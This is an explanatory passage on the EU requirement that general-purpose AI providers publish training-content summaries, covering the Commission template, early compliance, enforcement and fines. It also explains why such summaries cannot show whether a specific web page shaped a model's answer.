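European Union law requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. It does not require them to disclose individual documents. The summary requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

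The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. Smaller companies can list fewer. For commercially licensed data, providers need only confirm that they have such licences and give the type of content, such as text or images. They must name other private datasets only if these are publicly known.

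Compliance started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

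Even a complete summary can't serve as a citation. The template doesn't require providers to list the specific works they used, and the AI Office won't check whether a particular work was among them. The sailor's blog would probably be too small to appear in the list of domains. If it did appear, the list would show that the developer had used something from the site, but not which page, or whether that page influenced the model's answer about Marrick Point.
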